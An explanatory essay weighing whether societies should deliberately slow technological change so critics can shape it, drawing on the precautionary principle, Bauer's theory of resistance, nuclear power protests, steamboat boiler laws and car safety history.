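# Should Societies Slow Technological Change So That Critics Can Shape It?

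## What does it mean to slow a technology down so that critics can shape it?

Deliberate pacing means choosing how fast people develop, release or spread a technology, instead of leaving the speed to competition between firms or between states. Governments already do this with new medicines by requiring drug companies to complete several phases of trials before selling them. Some people want to slow other technologies too, to give critics time to change them. A critic here is anyone who publicly warns of a technology's harms or contests its design or terms of use. Critics can be affected workers, users, scientists or officials as well as full-time sceptics.

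People who want slower technological change argue that earlier technologies turned out fine partly because critics complained and designers and lawmakers gave way. This is their reply to the common argument that earlier technologies also caused worry and turned out fine. If they are right, a society whose technology changes too fast for critics to influence it loses something that earlier societies had. But if criticism made little difference, slowing down gives up years of benefit for very little.

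### The argument in steps

Here is the argument as four premises and a conclusion, each with the evidence that would count for or against it.

1. Critics notice harms that developers miss or have reason to ignore. The test is the record of early warnings: how many proved right, and how many were false alarms, meaning warnings that turned out to be unfounded after proper study. Famous successes settle little without the misses beside them.
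2. Their criticism changes designs, rules or uses. Historians would have to trace particular changes to particular pressure, and then face the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the critics. If engineers, insurers or customers would have fixed the fault anyway, the critics get no credit for it.
3. This takes time. Case histories can show how many years passed between the first warning and the remedy, and what filled them. Some of those years go on finding out whether a harm is real, and some go on a manufacturer's fight against a finding that scientists have already made. Slower release may do nothing to shorten the fight.
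4. The present pace leaves too little time. Here one would compare the years that criticism needs with the years a technology takes to become entrenched, that is, surrounded by investment, habits and interests that make it costly to alter.
5. So societies should reduce the pace. The best evidence is what happened when they did: whether critics used the time, whether anything improved, and what the delay cost.

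Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the last, which also assumes that the improvements would outweigh the harm from delay and that critics would get to use the extra time. Incumbents, the firms and professions whose position depends on the older technology or on existing rules, might use it instead. If criticism is slow and technology fast, a society can also pay for quicker monitoring and testing without slowing the technology.

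### What slowing can mean

Development is the making of a technology, deployment is putting it into use, and diffusion is its spread through society. A government can hold back one of these and leave the others alone. The choice matters because some harms come to light only in use. A stop to development leaves critics with little to examine, whereas a slow deployment lets them watch the thing work while it can hurt only a few people. (Students of technology know the underlying bind as the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change while nobody yet knows its effects, and hard to change by the time everybody does.)

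The tools for slowing a technology also differ. A moratorium temporarily stops an activity, usually while somebody studies a question. In a staged rollout, a developer releases the technology to a small group or area first and expands only if the findings allow it, much as in drug trials. Licensing makes release wait for an official's permission, so a great deal depends on the office that reviews applications. By 2016, chemical manufacturers were proposing several thousand new substances a year to the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose small staff could spend only weeks or months on each when several person-years would have been more appropriate. A tax makes moving quickly more expensive without forbidding it, and so does the loss of a tax break. American firms can deduct the cost of developing and marketing new products. A 2016 proposal would keep that deduction only for innovations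 that serve high social priorities and leave investors to fund everything else at their own risk. Its advocate guessed that this might halve the number of innovations each year, and conceded that the idea was outlandish by the standards of the day.

Most proposals to slow technology target just one. The case for slowing technology in general is that regulators, journalists and campaigners can watch only so much, so the more experiments a society runs at once, the less scrutiny each gets. On this view, even a harmless gadget is a problem because it draws attention away from dangerous ones. But a general slowdown is much harder to write into law. Kay points out in *We need to innovate fast* (2016) that even if officials only wanted products to last longer, they would have to decide which industries must comply, how short a "short cycle" is, and what counts as overuse of a material. The answers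 would keep changing as new products arrived.

### Earlier calls for a slower pace

People wanted a say over the speed of machinery long before anyone called for a pause in AI. The best-known case is the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s. More recently, the novelist and social critic Paul Goodman separated research from use in his 1969 essay "Can Technology Be Humane?" He wanted scientists to investigate and build working models in every direction, but wanted society to resist applying every new device. In the terms above, this slows deployment and leaves development alone. In a passage reproduced by Watters (2015), Goodman places the duty of caution on technologists themselves, ahead of government agencies. He wanted them to consider remote effects and to organise so that they had the power to stand up to management.

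In 2016 the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* published an exchange about the pace of innovation. Vogt's *How fast should we innovate?* (2016) opened it with a fairly narrow worry about scarce materials. Vogt wanted regulators to lengthen the life of products, which would mean fewer minor new versions, but wanted faster research on more abundant substitutes. Kay shared the worry but blamed short-term corporate incentives more than speed, and proposed prizes to steer innovation towards what societies need.

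The exchange also produced a broader case for slowing down, which comes closest to giving a mechanism for the third and fourth premises. No person or organisation can get a complex new technology right by analysis alone, so societies learn by trial and error. Problems need time to show up (asbestos workers took about 20 years to develop lung cancer). Somebody must then pay for data, have access to it, and explain the results to the people affected while they can still act. Somebody must also bring those people together with those in charge, who need a motive to negotiate. Haste undermines this process, as when the nuclear industry sold 1,000-megawatt reactors without waiting for operating experience with smaller ones, and spread to many countries before it knew what to do with the waste.

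This is a persuasive account of learning, but only part of it concerns time. A slowdown gives problems longer to appear. It does not by itself fund the data, create a forum or give a company any reason to listen, and a society that slowed down without those things might get the same technology later. Another complaint in the same exchange was that speed is the wrong thing to argue about, because a technology's direction and who decides it matter more. Steen (2021), who proposed the term "Slow Innovation" by analogy with Slow Food, partly accepts that complaint, using "slow" to call for attention to values other than speed and efficiency, not for slowing down for its own sake.

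Kentaro Toyama studies the social effects of digital technology at the University of Michigan. Soon after Oakland became the third American city to bar its own departments from using facial recognition, Toyama (2019) urged lawmakers to consider bans and moratoria on other emerging technologies as well. *Bring on the Technology Bans* says these restrictions "need not be permanent or absolute". Toyama argues that "skeptical forces deserve more support" because technology companies can outspend activists and wait for news coverage to fade. Under a moratorium, he argues, companies would have to seek legal and social permission before they release a product.

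Toyama's proposal relies on the claim that there is no hurry. Few people need a parcel in one hour instead of 24, and most digital products solve similarly minor problems. Toyama exempts anaesthesia, electric light, radio and vaccines as almost wholly good, but this list depends on hindsight. An official who must decide in advance does not know whether a new technology will prove as valuable as vaccines or as minor as delivery drones. The claim that innovators always underestimate the harm they do rests on examples such as pesticides and plastic bottles, with no count of the cases where they did not underestimate it.

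### The precautionary principle

Toyama's wish to make companies ask first resembles a legal idea, the precautionary principle. Its versions share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives as an early example a Swedish environmental law of 1969 that let the authorities restrict or ban an activity without showing that it would do damage, as long as the risk was not too remote. The guide also cites a useful distinction between prevention, which manages a risk that people understand, and precaution, which manages the wait for better information.

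The usual example of the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for delay but does little else. The strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drops the condition of cost-effectiveness, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Unlike Principle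 15, it also gives critics a formal place in the decision, by requiring an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected.

Neither text requires a ban. The European Parliament's *The precautionary principle* reports that most experts do not think the principle dictates any specific measure. Opponents often have a stricter version in mind. *Don't ban new technologies; experiment with them carefully* (Muldoon, 2019) defines the principle as a ban on new things until their supporters can show that no significant harm will follow, which goes further than Wingspread does.

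The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that no reasonable person could oppose the weak versions of the precautionary principle, but that the strong versions are incoherent. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against creating risk forbids regulating, doing nothing, and everything in between.

Philosophers have defended different decision rules as the precautionary one, and these rules can recommend opposite actions. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink there (a loss of 5), but the death of the lake would be worse (a loss of 12). Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die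 either way. One rule, called maximin, chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then a loss of 12, compared with 17 if the lake is treated and dies anyway. Another rule minimizes the largest possible regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the alternative would have. It favors treatment, because treating the lake needlessly adds a loss of 5, while failing to treat a lake that treatment would have saved adds a loss of 7.

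The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes limiting maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, to situations that meet four conditions. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the decision-makers care little for gains above the safe minimum, the options they reject could end unacceptably, and the threat is realistic. These conditions help to sort Toyama's examples. People may well care little about faster parcels, but a sky full of drones is hardly an unacceptable outcome in Gardiner's sense. A new medicine fails the second condition because patients care a great deal about the gain.

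### The case for leaving people free to build

Opponents of a slowdown begin with the benefits technology has already brought. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave that year's economics prize to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for explaining growth driven by innovation. The academy wrote, in a statement carried by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2025), that two centuries of sustained growth have "lifted vast numbers of people out of poverty". The Nobel Prize (2025) background paper adds that Mokyr's work also shows how important it is for a society to permit change, because innovation threatens established interests. If so, a general power to delay technology would be dangerous, because the threatened interests would be the first to use it.

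Opponents also appeal to a principle about liberty, which the American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he argues that experiments with new technologies should be lawful unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. This puts the burden of proof on the critic, whereas Wingspread puts it on the innovator. Much of the disagreement about pace is about who should bear that burden, because when the evidence is uncertain, either side can win by making the other prove its case.

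Under the liberal default, as the philosopher Muldoon describes it, people try things, courts handle the first injuries, and rules follow once a pattern emerges. When American cities were considering bans on dockless electric scooters, *Consumer Reports* had found more than 1,500 injuries. Muldoon compares these with 38.5 million rides, or roughly one injury per 26,000 rides, and points out that some riders would otherwise have taken a car, which is far more dangerous. Critics still have a role under this approach, but they act after a technology's release, when they have evidence to work with.

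Correcting a technology after its release works well for scooters, because a broken wrist shows up the same day and a city can remove the scooters the same week. Asbestos took much longer to show its harms and to remove. Muldoon accepts precaution for irreversible harms, such as lead in drinking water, but holds that new technologies don't generally cause them. Toyama thinks digital technologies do, because anyone can copy them. For example, hacking techniques that the US National Security Agency developed later turned up in attacks by China, Russia and North Korea. The two disagree more about how fast harms appear and whether anyone can undo them than about progress. People fear that facial recognition will create a lasting power to track them, and Muldoon too thought that San Francisco's ban on municipal use might be sensible.

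A frank defence of slowing technology in general appears in a forum discussion of *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an April 2023 post about advanced AI. One commenter objected to the wider mood against change, arguing that technology had been among the most important causes of better lives and that people should be free to build and sell what the law allows. Another felt conflicted but was inclined to accept that more deliberate change would have been better even in the past, because progress had gone well partly by luck. Some invention might have let a small group destroy the world, or birth rates might have stayed high, so that population growth cancelled out the gains and kept most people poor. This commenter asked why, if the present course carried a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, a general slowdown that cut the risk to 10% or 1% would not be worth the lower living standards.

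The point about luck is sound, since a good outcome does not show that the gamble was a good one, and nobody can rerun the last two centuries to learn how often they end badly. But the percentages rest on the disputed assumption that going slower would make the world safer. A general slowdown delays vaccines as well as weapons. It also leaves people exposed for longer to existing dangers, including those that a later invention would have removed.

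## How do critics change a technology?

The case for slowing a technology down depends on critics being able to change that technology. The social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) gives a detailed account of how they do so in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*. Earlier researchers had mostly asked why people resist new machines, but Bauer asked what effects their resistance has. He proposed that it affects an innovation much as acute pain affects a body. A walker with a stone in one shoe feels that something is wrong, stops admiring the view, finds the cause and takes off the shoe. In Bauer's thesis, resistance likewise alerts people to a problem, draws their attention to it, and leads them to evaluate and change what they are doing.

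He uses "resistance" to mean activity that the innovators did not expect, from occupying a building site to quietly not using a new computer system. He calls this activity "opposition" once an institution gives objectors a regular channel, such as a public hearing.

### Resistance as pain

The last chapter of Bauer's edited collection *Resistance to new technology* (1995) examines the effects of resistance one at a time, drawing on his study of a software project in a Swiss bank. Resistance signals to the people running a project that something is wrong, but it is a poor guide to what the problem is. Pain, similarly, is better at making someone stop than at locating the injury. So protesters can be right that a project is in trouble but mistaken about the reason.

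Attention matters because a project team can discuss only so many subjects at once. Funding, recruitment and lobbying compete for its time, and protesters push their complaint to the top of the agenda. The team then has to evaluate that complaint, which may come from dislike of the technology itself, distrust of the company or fear of the consequences. Critics also study the technology, and some learn enough to find real faults. The result can be anything from a small design change to abandoning the project. At the very least, the project slows down because the team spends time on the dispute that it would have spent on building.

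Bauer would judge an organisation's sensitivity by how quickly it changes something after noticing resistance. Innovators can delay that change by treating criticism as a sign of illness. In the nineteenth century, bad reactions to railways, including a frenzy at the sight of a passing locomotive, were diagnosed as siderodromophobia. In the American nuclear debate, some people attributed opposition to "nuclear phobia". Bauer (1995), in *Technophobia*, objects that such labels are not neutral. If opposition is treated as an illness, innovators have no reason to examine the reactor.

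### Finding out by arguing

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, argued in the 1980s that public controversies are an informal kind of technology assessment. In the formal kind, a government office asks experts to study a technology's likely effects. In a controversy, each side has a motive to find evidence that the other has missed, and officials can learn from watching. In the early 1960s, for example, a utility wanted to build a reactor at Ravenswood, on New York's East River. The city council, two citizen groups, a scientists' committee on radiation and David Lilienthal, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, all objected. Lilienthal thought the site was too close to millions of people. He also became a spokesman for coal producers. Critics of a technology often have a rival interest to defend, but their objections to a site can still be right.

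Disputes like this usually start late, when a company has already chosen a place and a design. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe an attempt to start earlier. Its practitioners, mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark, bring new participants into the discussion while designers are still at work. This could suit a fast-moving technology, because the discussion can begin without stopping the work. But it runs into the Collingridge dilemma, since people who join early do not yet know how the technology will affect them.

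The economist Brendan Markey-Towler (2018), in *Doomsaying about new technology helps make it better*, focuses more on how people use a technology than on how engineers design it. A new technology has no established rules for its use. Enthusiasts exaggerate what it can do, doom-sayers exaggerate its dangers, and society gradually learns from their dispute when to use it and when not to. On this account, even an overstated warning can be useful because it offsets hype.

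That is plausible, but Markey-Towler gives no reason to think that the quarrel will produce good rules, or produce them soon enough. His main example is nuclear technology, and the dangers he lists are Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and fallout. Presumably many of the nuclear rules came from accidents rather than argument.

### The routes from complaint to change

Critics can seldom change a technology themselves. Someone who controls a design, a budget or a law has to do it, usually for their own reasons.

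| Route | Who must respond | What makes them respond |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | The developer or manufacturer | Delay, lost sales or a refused permit would cost more than the change |
| Safety standards | Regulators, then every firm they license | Regulators want to keep public trust; firms want to keep their licences |
| Liability | Courts and insurers, then the firm | Damages and higher premiums |
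| Legislation | Lawmakers, or voters in a referendum | Press coverage and the next election |
| Consumer refusal | Sellers and their investors | Falling revenue |
| Redirected research | Public funders, universities and companies | Political pressure on grants, or a market for an alternative |
| Warnings that prevent what they predict | Anyone able to avert the harm | Fear of the predicted outcome |

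Several of these routes appeared in the British dispute over premium-rate telephone lines, which Miles and Thomas describe in Bauer's collection. The lines offered sports results, horoscopes, group chat and sex talk, and their revenue grew from nothing to £130 million a year between 1986 and 1988. Callers often weren't the ones paying for the telephone, and parents and employers complained when the bills arrived. People also worried that paedophiles might use children's chatlines to make contact. British Telecom, concerned about its image, dropped its own chatlines in 1987 although they were highly successful. Operators later had to let customers block the numbers free of charge where their exchanges allowed it, and compensation funds repaid people for calls others had made without permission. A new independent committee, funded from the industry's revenue, could order operators to withdraw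 a line. In 1992 the telecommunications regulator banned these chatlines altogether.

Miles and Thomas point out that the service would have caused less fuss if fewer people had used it. An unpopular product can fail without a campaign against it. Prestel, an earlier British system for reading text information on a screen, failed as a mass medium because too few households wanted it.

Liability works only for harms that a court will recognise. By the early 1990s many people who typed for a living had painful wrists and arms, a complaint known as repetitive strain injury. Bauer notes that in 1993 a British judge rejected a claim for compensation and called the term "meaningless". After a ruling like that, an employer had little financial reason to buy better keyboards.

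Critics can close one line of research or open another. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist, cites moral opposition in the United States that stopped federal funding for fetal tissue research. The historian Robert Bud argues that officials in the 1970s promoted biotechnology partly in response to public dislike of older industries. It promised growth with less pollution and less oil, and the British government subsidised the fungal protein now sold as Quorn, although the people complaining about chemical works had not asked for it.

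Critics are hardest to credit when their warnings prevent what they predict. Bauer observes that expecting a disaster can lead people to avert it. If they succeed, the warning afterwards looks just like a false alarm.

### Protest and nuclear power

Nuclear power is the fullest test of Bauer's four functions, because protesters fought it for decades in many countries. Dieter Rucht, who compares those struggles in the same collection, finds the first signals well before the mass movement. In the early 1960s, local people in California opposed a reactor at Bodega Head because the site was close to a geological fault, but they did not reject nuclear power itself. Early objectors mostly complained about a particular site, low-level radiation, or a weak containment structure, which is meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident.

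Nuclear risk drew wider attention at the end of the 1960s. American scientists formed the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1968 and took part in hearings on it, and their arguments soon spread to Europe. Bauer thinks dissident insiders like these make resistance more effective because they are loyal to both their science and the public. The oil crisis of 1973 put energy on every government's agenda. At Wyhl, in south-western Germany, local groups occupied a construction site for several months, and other groups in Germany and abroad copied them.

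Evaluation took place largely in licensing hearings and in court, where opponents could question a company's experts and call their own. Governments expanded formal rights to take part only slightly, but a lawsuit could delay construction even if it failed. Because the company had already borrowed money, each year of delay made the plant more expensive. Licensing therefore gave protesters financial influence even where they had no vote.

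Critics most clearly changed where reactors were built. The utility planning a reactor at Bodega Head gave up in 1964 after a four-year struggle, and the Ravenswood plan was abandoned the next year. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission rejected a reactor at Corral Canyon, near Malibu. Critics of planned reactors in Oregon, Vermont and Florida failed to stop them but obtained better cooling systems. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, but never switched it on because 50.4% of voters opposed it in a 1978 referendum.

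Safety rules changed more widely. Rucht counts tighter standards for emergency cooling, containment and control systems as the most significant general result of the protests. These standards could also spread, since people in a country with no protest movement of its own could point to a neighboring country's rules. Meeting them also cost money. Bauer reports that by 1980 a unit of nuclear electricity cost 571% of what it had in 1968. Inflation was high and interest rates were rising in those years, and he claims only that public scrutiny was part of the reason the economics changed.

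Protest is a much weaker explanation of how many reactors a country built. Rucht scored 16 countries on how large and disruptive their protests were, and compared the scores with what became of the capacity each had on order or under construction in 1974. West Germany, with the strongest resistance, had exactly the planned amount in operation by 1988. France had the second-strongest resistance and two and a half times its planned capacity. Italy, where protest was slight, completed none. Still, countries with more resistance tended to complete less of what they had planned. Among the eight with the most resistance, the median programme fell short by about half, while among the six with a little resistance, the median programme met its target. Belgium and Canada, which had no significant protest, both exceeded theirs.

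The scores are Rucht's own estimates, and 1988 may have been too early to judge. Germany has since given up nuclear power, which the publisher of Augustine's *Taking on Technocracy* calls one of the most successful popular revolts against technocratic thinking in modern times. This was not necessarily an improvement, because closing working reactors has led to deaths and cost money. The evidence that protest changed the technology itself is strongest for safer designs and the rejection of some bad sites.

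### Are critics getting faster?

Bauer also estimates that in Europe, public controversy followed the first innovations by about 20 years for nuclear power, 12 to 15 years for information technology, and about 8 to 10 years for biotechnology. He infers that the public was becoming more sensitive to technological issues, and suggests that institutions had learned from the nuclear dispute. Movements leave behind organisations, tactics and experienced people that later movements can draw on.

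If this is right, it weakens part of the case for a slowdown. Technology may be changing faster, but critics are also responding faster, and if they are keeping up, there is no need to slow technology down for their sake.

These figures are weak evidence, however. There are only three, and Bauer took his data on press coverage from Germany for nuclear power and biotechnology but from Italy for computers. The starting points are also uncertain. His list of commercial firsts in information technology runs from 1954 to the IBM personal computer of 1981, so the lag before press coverage peaked in 1984 could be anywhere from three to 30 years. And the lag ends when the controversy starts, which may be long before anyone changes the technology. Bauer describes public opinion as feedback on a process already under way.

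Even a real fall in the lag would not show that critics had become quicker at spotting the slow-developing harms that a slower rollout might catch, such as the asbestos workers' cancers.

### Where the comparison with pain fails

Resistance to a technology, like pain, is useful when it is roughly in proportion to the damage. Bauer found that resistance was strongest against nuclear power, weaker against biotechnology and weakest against information technology. He explains this partly by the kind of risk and partly by the kind of choice. A nuclear accident is unlikely but enormous, and a country must accept or reject a power station that everyone can see. Computers do small harms to many people, who can each decide how much to use them. Neither the kind of risk nor the kind of choice measures total damage, so the technology that meets the most resistance is not necessarily the one that does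 the most harm.

In a 1970s survey, 76% of people wanted privacy recognised as a fundamental right. Nelkin, writing in the early 1990s, thought information technology intruded on privacy more than biotechnology did, yet Americans organised against biotechnology instead. Small farmers feared for their livelihoods and animal-rights groups already had members to mobilise, whereas people whose personal data had leaked were scattered and hard to bring together. So a severe harm may cause little protest if its victims do not know each other.

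Bauer concedes that resistance can also be out of proportion or point to a problem that does not exist, much as an amputee may feel pain in a missing limb. When managers ignore a complaint, it can become a permanent conflict, which he compares to chronic pain. Santiago (2022) notes in *Painful Truth* that pain may be a symptom of illness or a sign of disorder in the nervous system itself. A movement with staff, donors and a reputation might likewise carry on after engineers have fixed the fault. But a company accused of a real fault will say the same about its critics, and the comparison with pain offers no way to tell who is right.

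The theory is also hard to refute, which is a more basic problem. Bauer (1995), in *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, calls his ideas speculative and treats harmful resistance as possible but secondary. If protest improves a reactor, the alarm has worked. If protest closes the reactor, as at Zwentendorf, one observer will say it prevented harm and another will say it shut down a safe plant. The protest can't show who is right, because that depends on how dangerous the plant was, which takes an engineering study to determine.

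The sociologist Ian Welsh complained in *Appeasing the Luddites* (1996), his review of the collection for Times Higher Education, that the analogy "lacks elasticity" and that the book neglects why people resist. Those reasons can affect which changes will satisfy critics. For example, a better cooling system may satisfy people who fear a meltdown, but not people who think the operator lies to them.

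A body also has one nervous system, so the person who feels the pain can move the hand. In a society, the people who live beside a plant feel the harm, while a distant company or ministry controls the design. Bauer accepts that nobody has a privileged position from which to observe the whole. People's complaints have to travel through courts, elections, markets and newspapers, and governments can block them. Bauer says one could argue that the suppression of protest may have contributed to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster by allowing lower safety standards, but he does not present this as a finding. Rucht has firmer evidence from Western Europe that, by the late 1980s, a country's nuclear programme depended partly on how easily challengers could take part in the decision and how united the state was in carrying it out. France, where protesters faced a system that strongly favoured nuclear power,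 was the country that built far more than it had planned.

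## Did earlier technologies turn out well because of their critics?

Nuclear power is hard to use as a test of whether critics improve technology, because people still disagree about whether it turned out well. Steamboats, cars and refrigerators are easier cases, because few people wish they had never been invented. Steamboat boilers exploded, cars ran people over, and the gases in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer. Critics complained about each of these hazards for years before governments did anything effective.

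### How to tell whether critics made the difference

To judge whether a safety law reduced deaths, researchers should compare the death rate after the law with the old trend, extended past the date of the law. Comparing it only with the rate before the law isn't enough, because a rate that is already falling will probably be lower after any law, including a useless one. The comparison should also use deaths per mile instead of total deaths, because total deaths can rise as a technology spreads, even while it becomes safer to use.

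A comparison with a place or product that missed the reform is even better, though one does not always exist. Even then, engineers, insurers or richer customers may have done more than critics to bring about the reform.

Even a clear success for critics would not show that slowing down works. The critics' contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the technology had spread just as fast with nobody complaining. Judging a slowdown requires a different comparison, with the same critics but slower growth. Improvement does not always require slower growth, since a carmaker can redesign its steering columns in the same year that it sells a record number of cars. A case supports slowing only if slower growth would have spared people harm before the remedy came, or brought the remedy sooner, and if that benefit would have outweighed the losses from delay.

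### Boilers on the western rivers

In 1824 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbor. A congressman proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill died. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and other western states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state.

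The steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers spent five years on experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. But only 500 separate copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers read it.

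Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but didn't specify what they should check. Their only pay was $5 per visit from the boat's owner. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

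According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress legislated again. The new law limited boilers' working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats also needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the system, and local inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. Congress had taken 28 years from the *Aetna* explosion to pass a strong law.

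Historians had long described this as public outcry overcoming a failed free market. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested that account with new estimates of traffic on the Mississippi and the other western rivers. The table gives averages of their yearly figures, which count both passengers and crew.

| Years | Travel per year (million person-miles) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
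|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 | 44 | 238 |
| 1834–38 | 465 | 23 | 250 |
| 1839–43 | 776 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 1,699 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2,594 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell by more than half after the 1838 law, but it had already been falling quickly. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, they found no effect of the 1838 law but a large effect of the 1852 law. If the earlier pattern had continued, these rivers would have had about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, rather than the 47 that occurred. At about 12 deaths per explosion in those years, the difference comes to about 1,000 lives.

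However, the difference shrank with time, from a predicted explosion rate more than four times the actual rate in 1853 to less than twice in 1860. So the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. One was the "doctor pump", which many boats had before 1852. Most boilers exploded at or near a dock, because the old pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped feeding water whenever the boat stopped. The doctor pump kept the boiler full. Ownership was also passing from large groups to single owners, who had more reason to supervise their engineers. Nobody has separated out the effect of insurance, and 36 years of data are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the 1838 law.

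Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal rules. Even so, the critics would deserve some credit, since the outcry over the *Helen McGregor* led to the research. The 1852 law also had support from western boat owners, who wanted a new system partly so that the government would pay for inspections.

Steamboat travel on the western rivers grew fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, and it kept growing after the law, by more than a third in the first five years.

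A slowdown would have saved some lives. Boiler explosions killed about 1,560 people on these rivers between 1839 and 1852, while the weak law was in force. If Congress had frozen traffic at its 1838 level, and the danger per mile had still fallen as it did, the toll would have been about 730. But half the travel would also have been lost, and some of those passengers would have gone by stagecoach, which was probably much more dangerous. And if boilermakers learned from running boats rather than simply over time, a freeze would have kept the remaining boats dangerous for longer. Passengers in 1838 lacked proper inspections, which Congress could have ordered without reducing traffic.

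### The fight over the street

Car critics had less success. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. Parents, teachers, judges and police officers complained, and most of them thought the driver was the intruder. People had always walked and played in the street, and in 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour.

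Drivers ignored such limits, so critics asked for a change to the car itself. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor that would cut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Many police chiefs also supported the idea. When a magazine surveyed them a few years later, 318 favored compulsory governors and 161 opposed them.

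The motor trade spent money to defeat the ordinance. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that supporters bought quarter-page advertisements, while opponents bought full-page ones warning of an enormous loss of business. The ordinance lost, by seven to one according to a local newspaper.

Norton says the scare convinced car dealers, motor clubs and taxi companies that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for. They promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. At a safety parade in New York, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Laws against jaywalking followed. KCUR (2026) reports that the first American jaywalking arrests were in Kansas City in 1912, but Norton, in an interview with Hill (2025)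 in *Walk don't walk actually just don't walk*, treats a 1925 Los Angeles traffic ordinance as the model for the rest of the country. By 1930 most Americans accepted, sometimes grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for cars.

Advertising alone is unlikely to explain a seven-to-one margin. Many voters drove, hoped to drive, or doubted that the device would work, and some historians think Americans simply preferred cars. Whatever the reason, the critics did not get the design change they wanted, and pedestrians lost a claim to the street that courts had generally upheld.

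Driving still became safer without governors or federal safety standards. National Safety Council figures, which Langlois and colleagues reproduce for comparison with steamboats, show that deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell 42%, from 18.2 in the mid-1920s to 10.5 in the mid-1940s. Some of the fall probably reflects better roads, brakes and driving. Some probably also reflects the pedestrians' defeat, since fewer children are killed in the street once their parents forbid them to play there. That lowers the death rate, but the people who gave up the street might not have considered it an improvement.

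Car use also grew quickly despite its critics. The number of registered motor vehicles in the United States roughly tripled during the 1920s. Slower growth might have let cities settle the rules while drivers were still a small minority. But it would also have given the motor clubs, which were better organised than the critics, more time to campaign.

### Ralph Nader and the safer car

Critics won a design change four decades later. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes survivable but preferred to spend money on styling. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. In September 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Within a few years manufacturers had to fit seat belts, padded interiors, and steering columns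 that would collapse instead of spearing the driver.

Nader's influence on the law is unusually easy to trace, but it is harder to tell how the law affected deaths. Here are the deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles around the time of the law, from the same National Safety Council series.

| Year | Deaths | Change since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 (average) | 10.5 | |
| 1957 | 6.0 | −43% |
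| 1967 | 5.5 | −8% |
| 1977 | 3.4 | −39% |
| 1987 | 2.6 | −21% |

The death rate barely fell in the decade before the standards and fell faster in the decade after them, which suggests that Nader's criticism helped. But the rate had fallen just as fast after the Second World War, without any federal standards. The national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress imposed in 1974 during the oil crisis, also saved lives.

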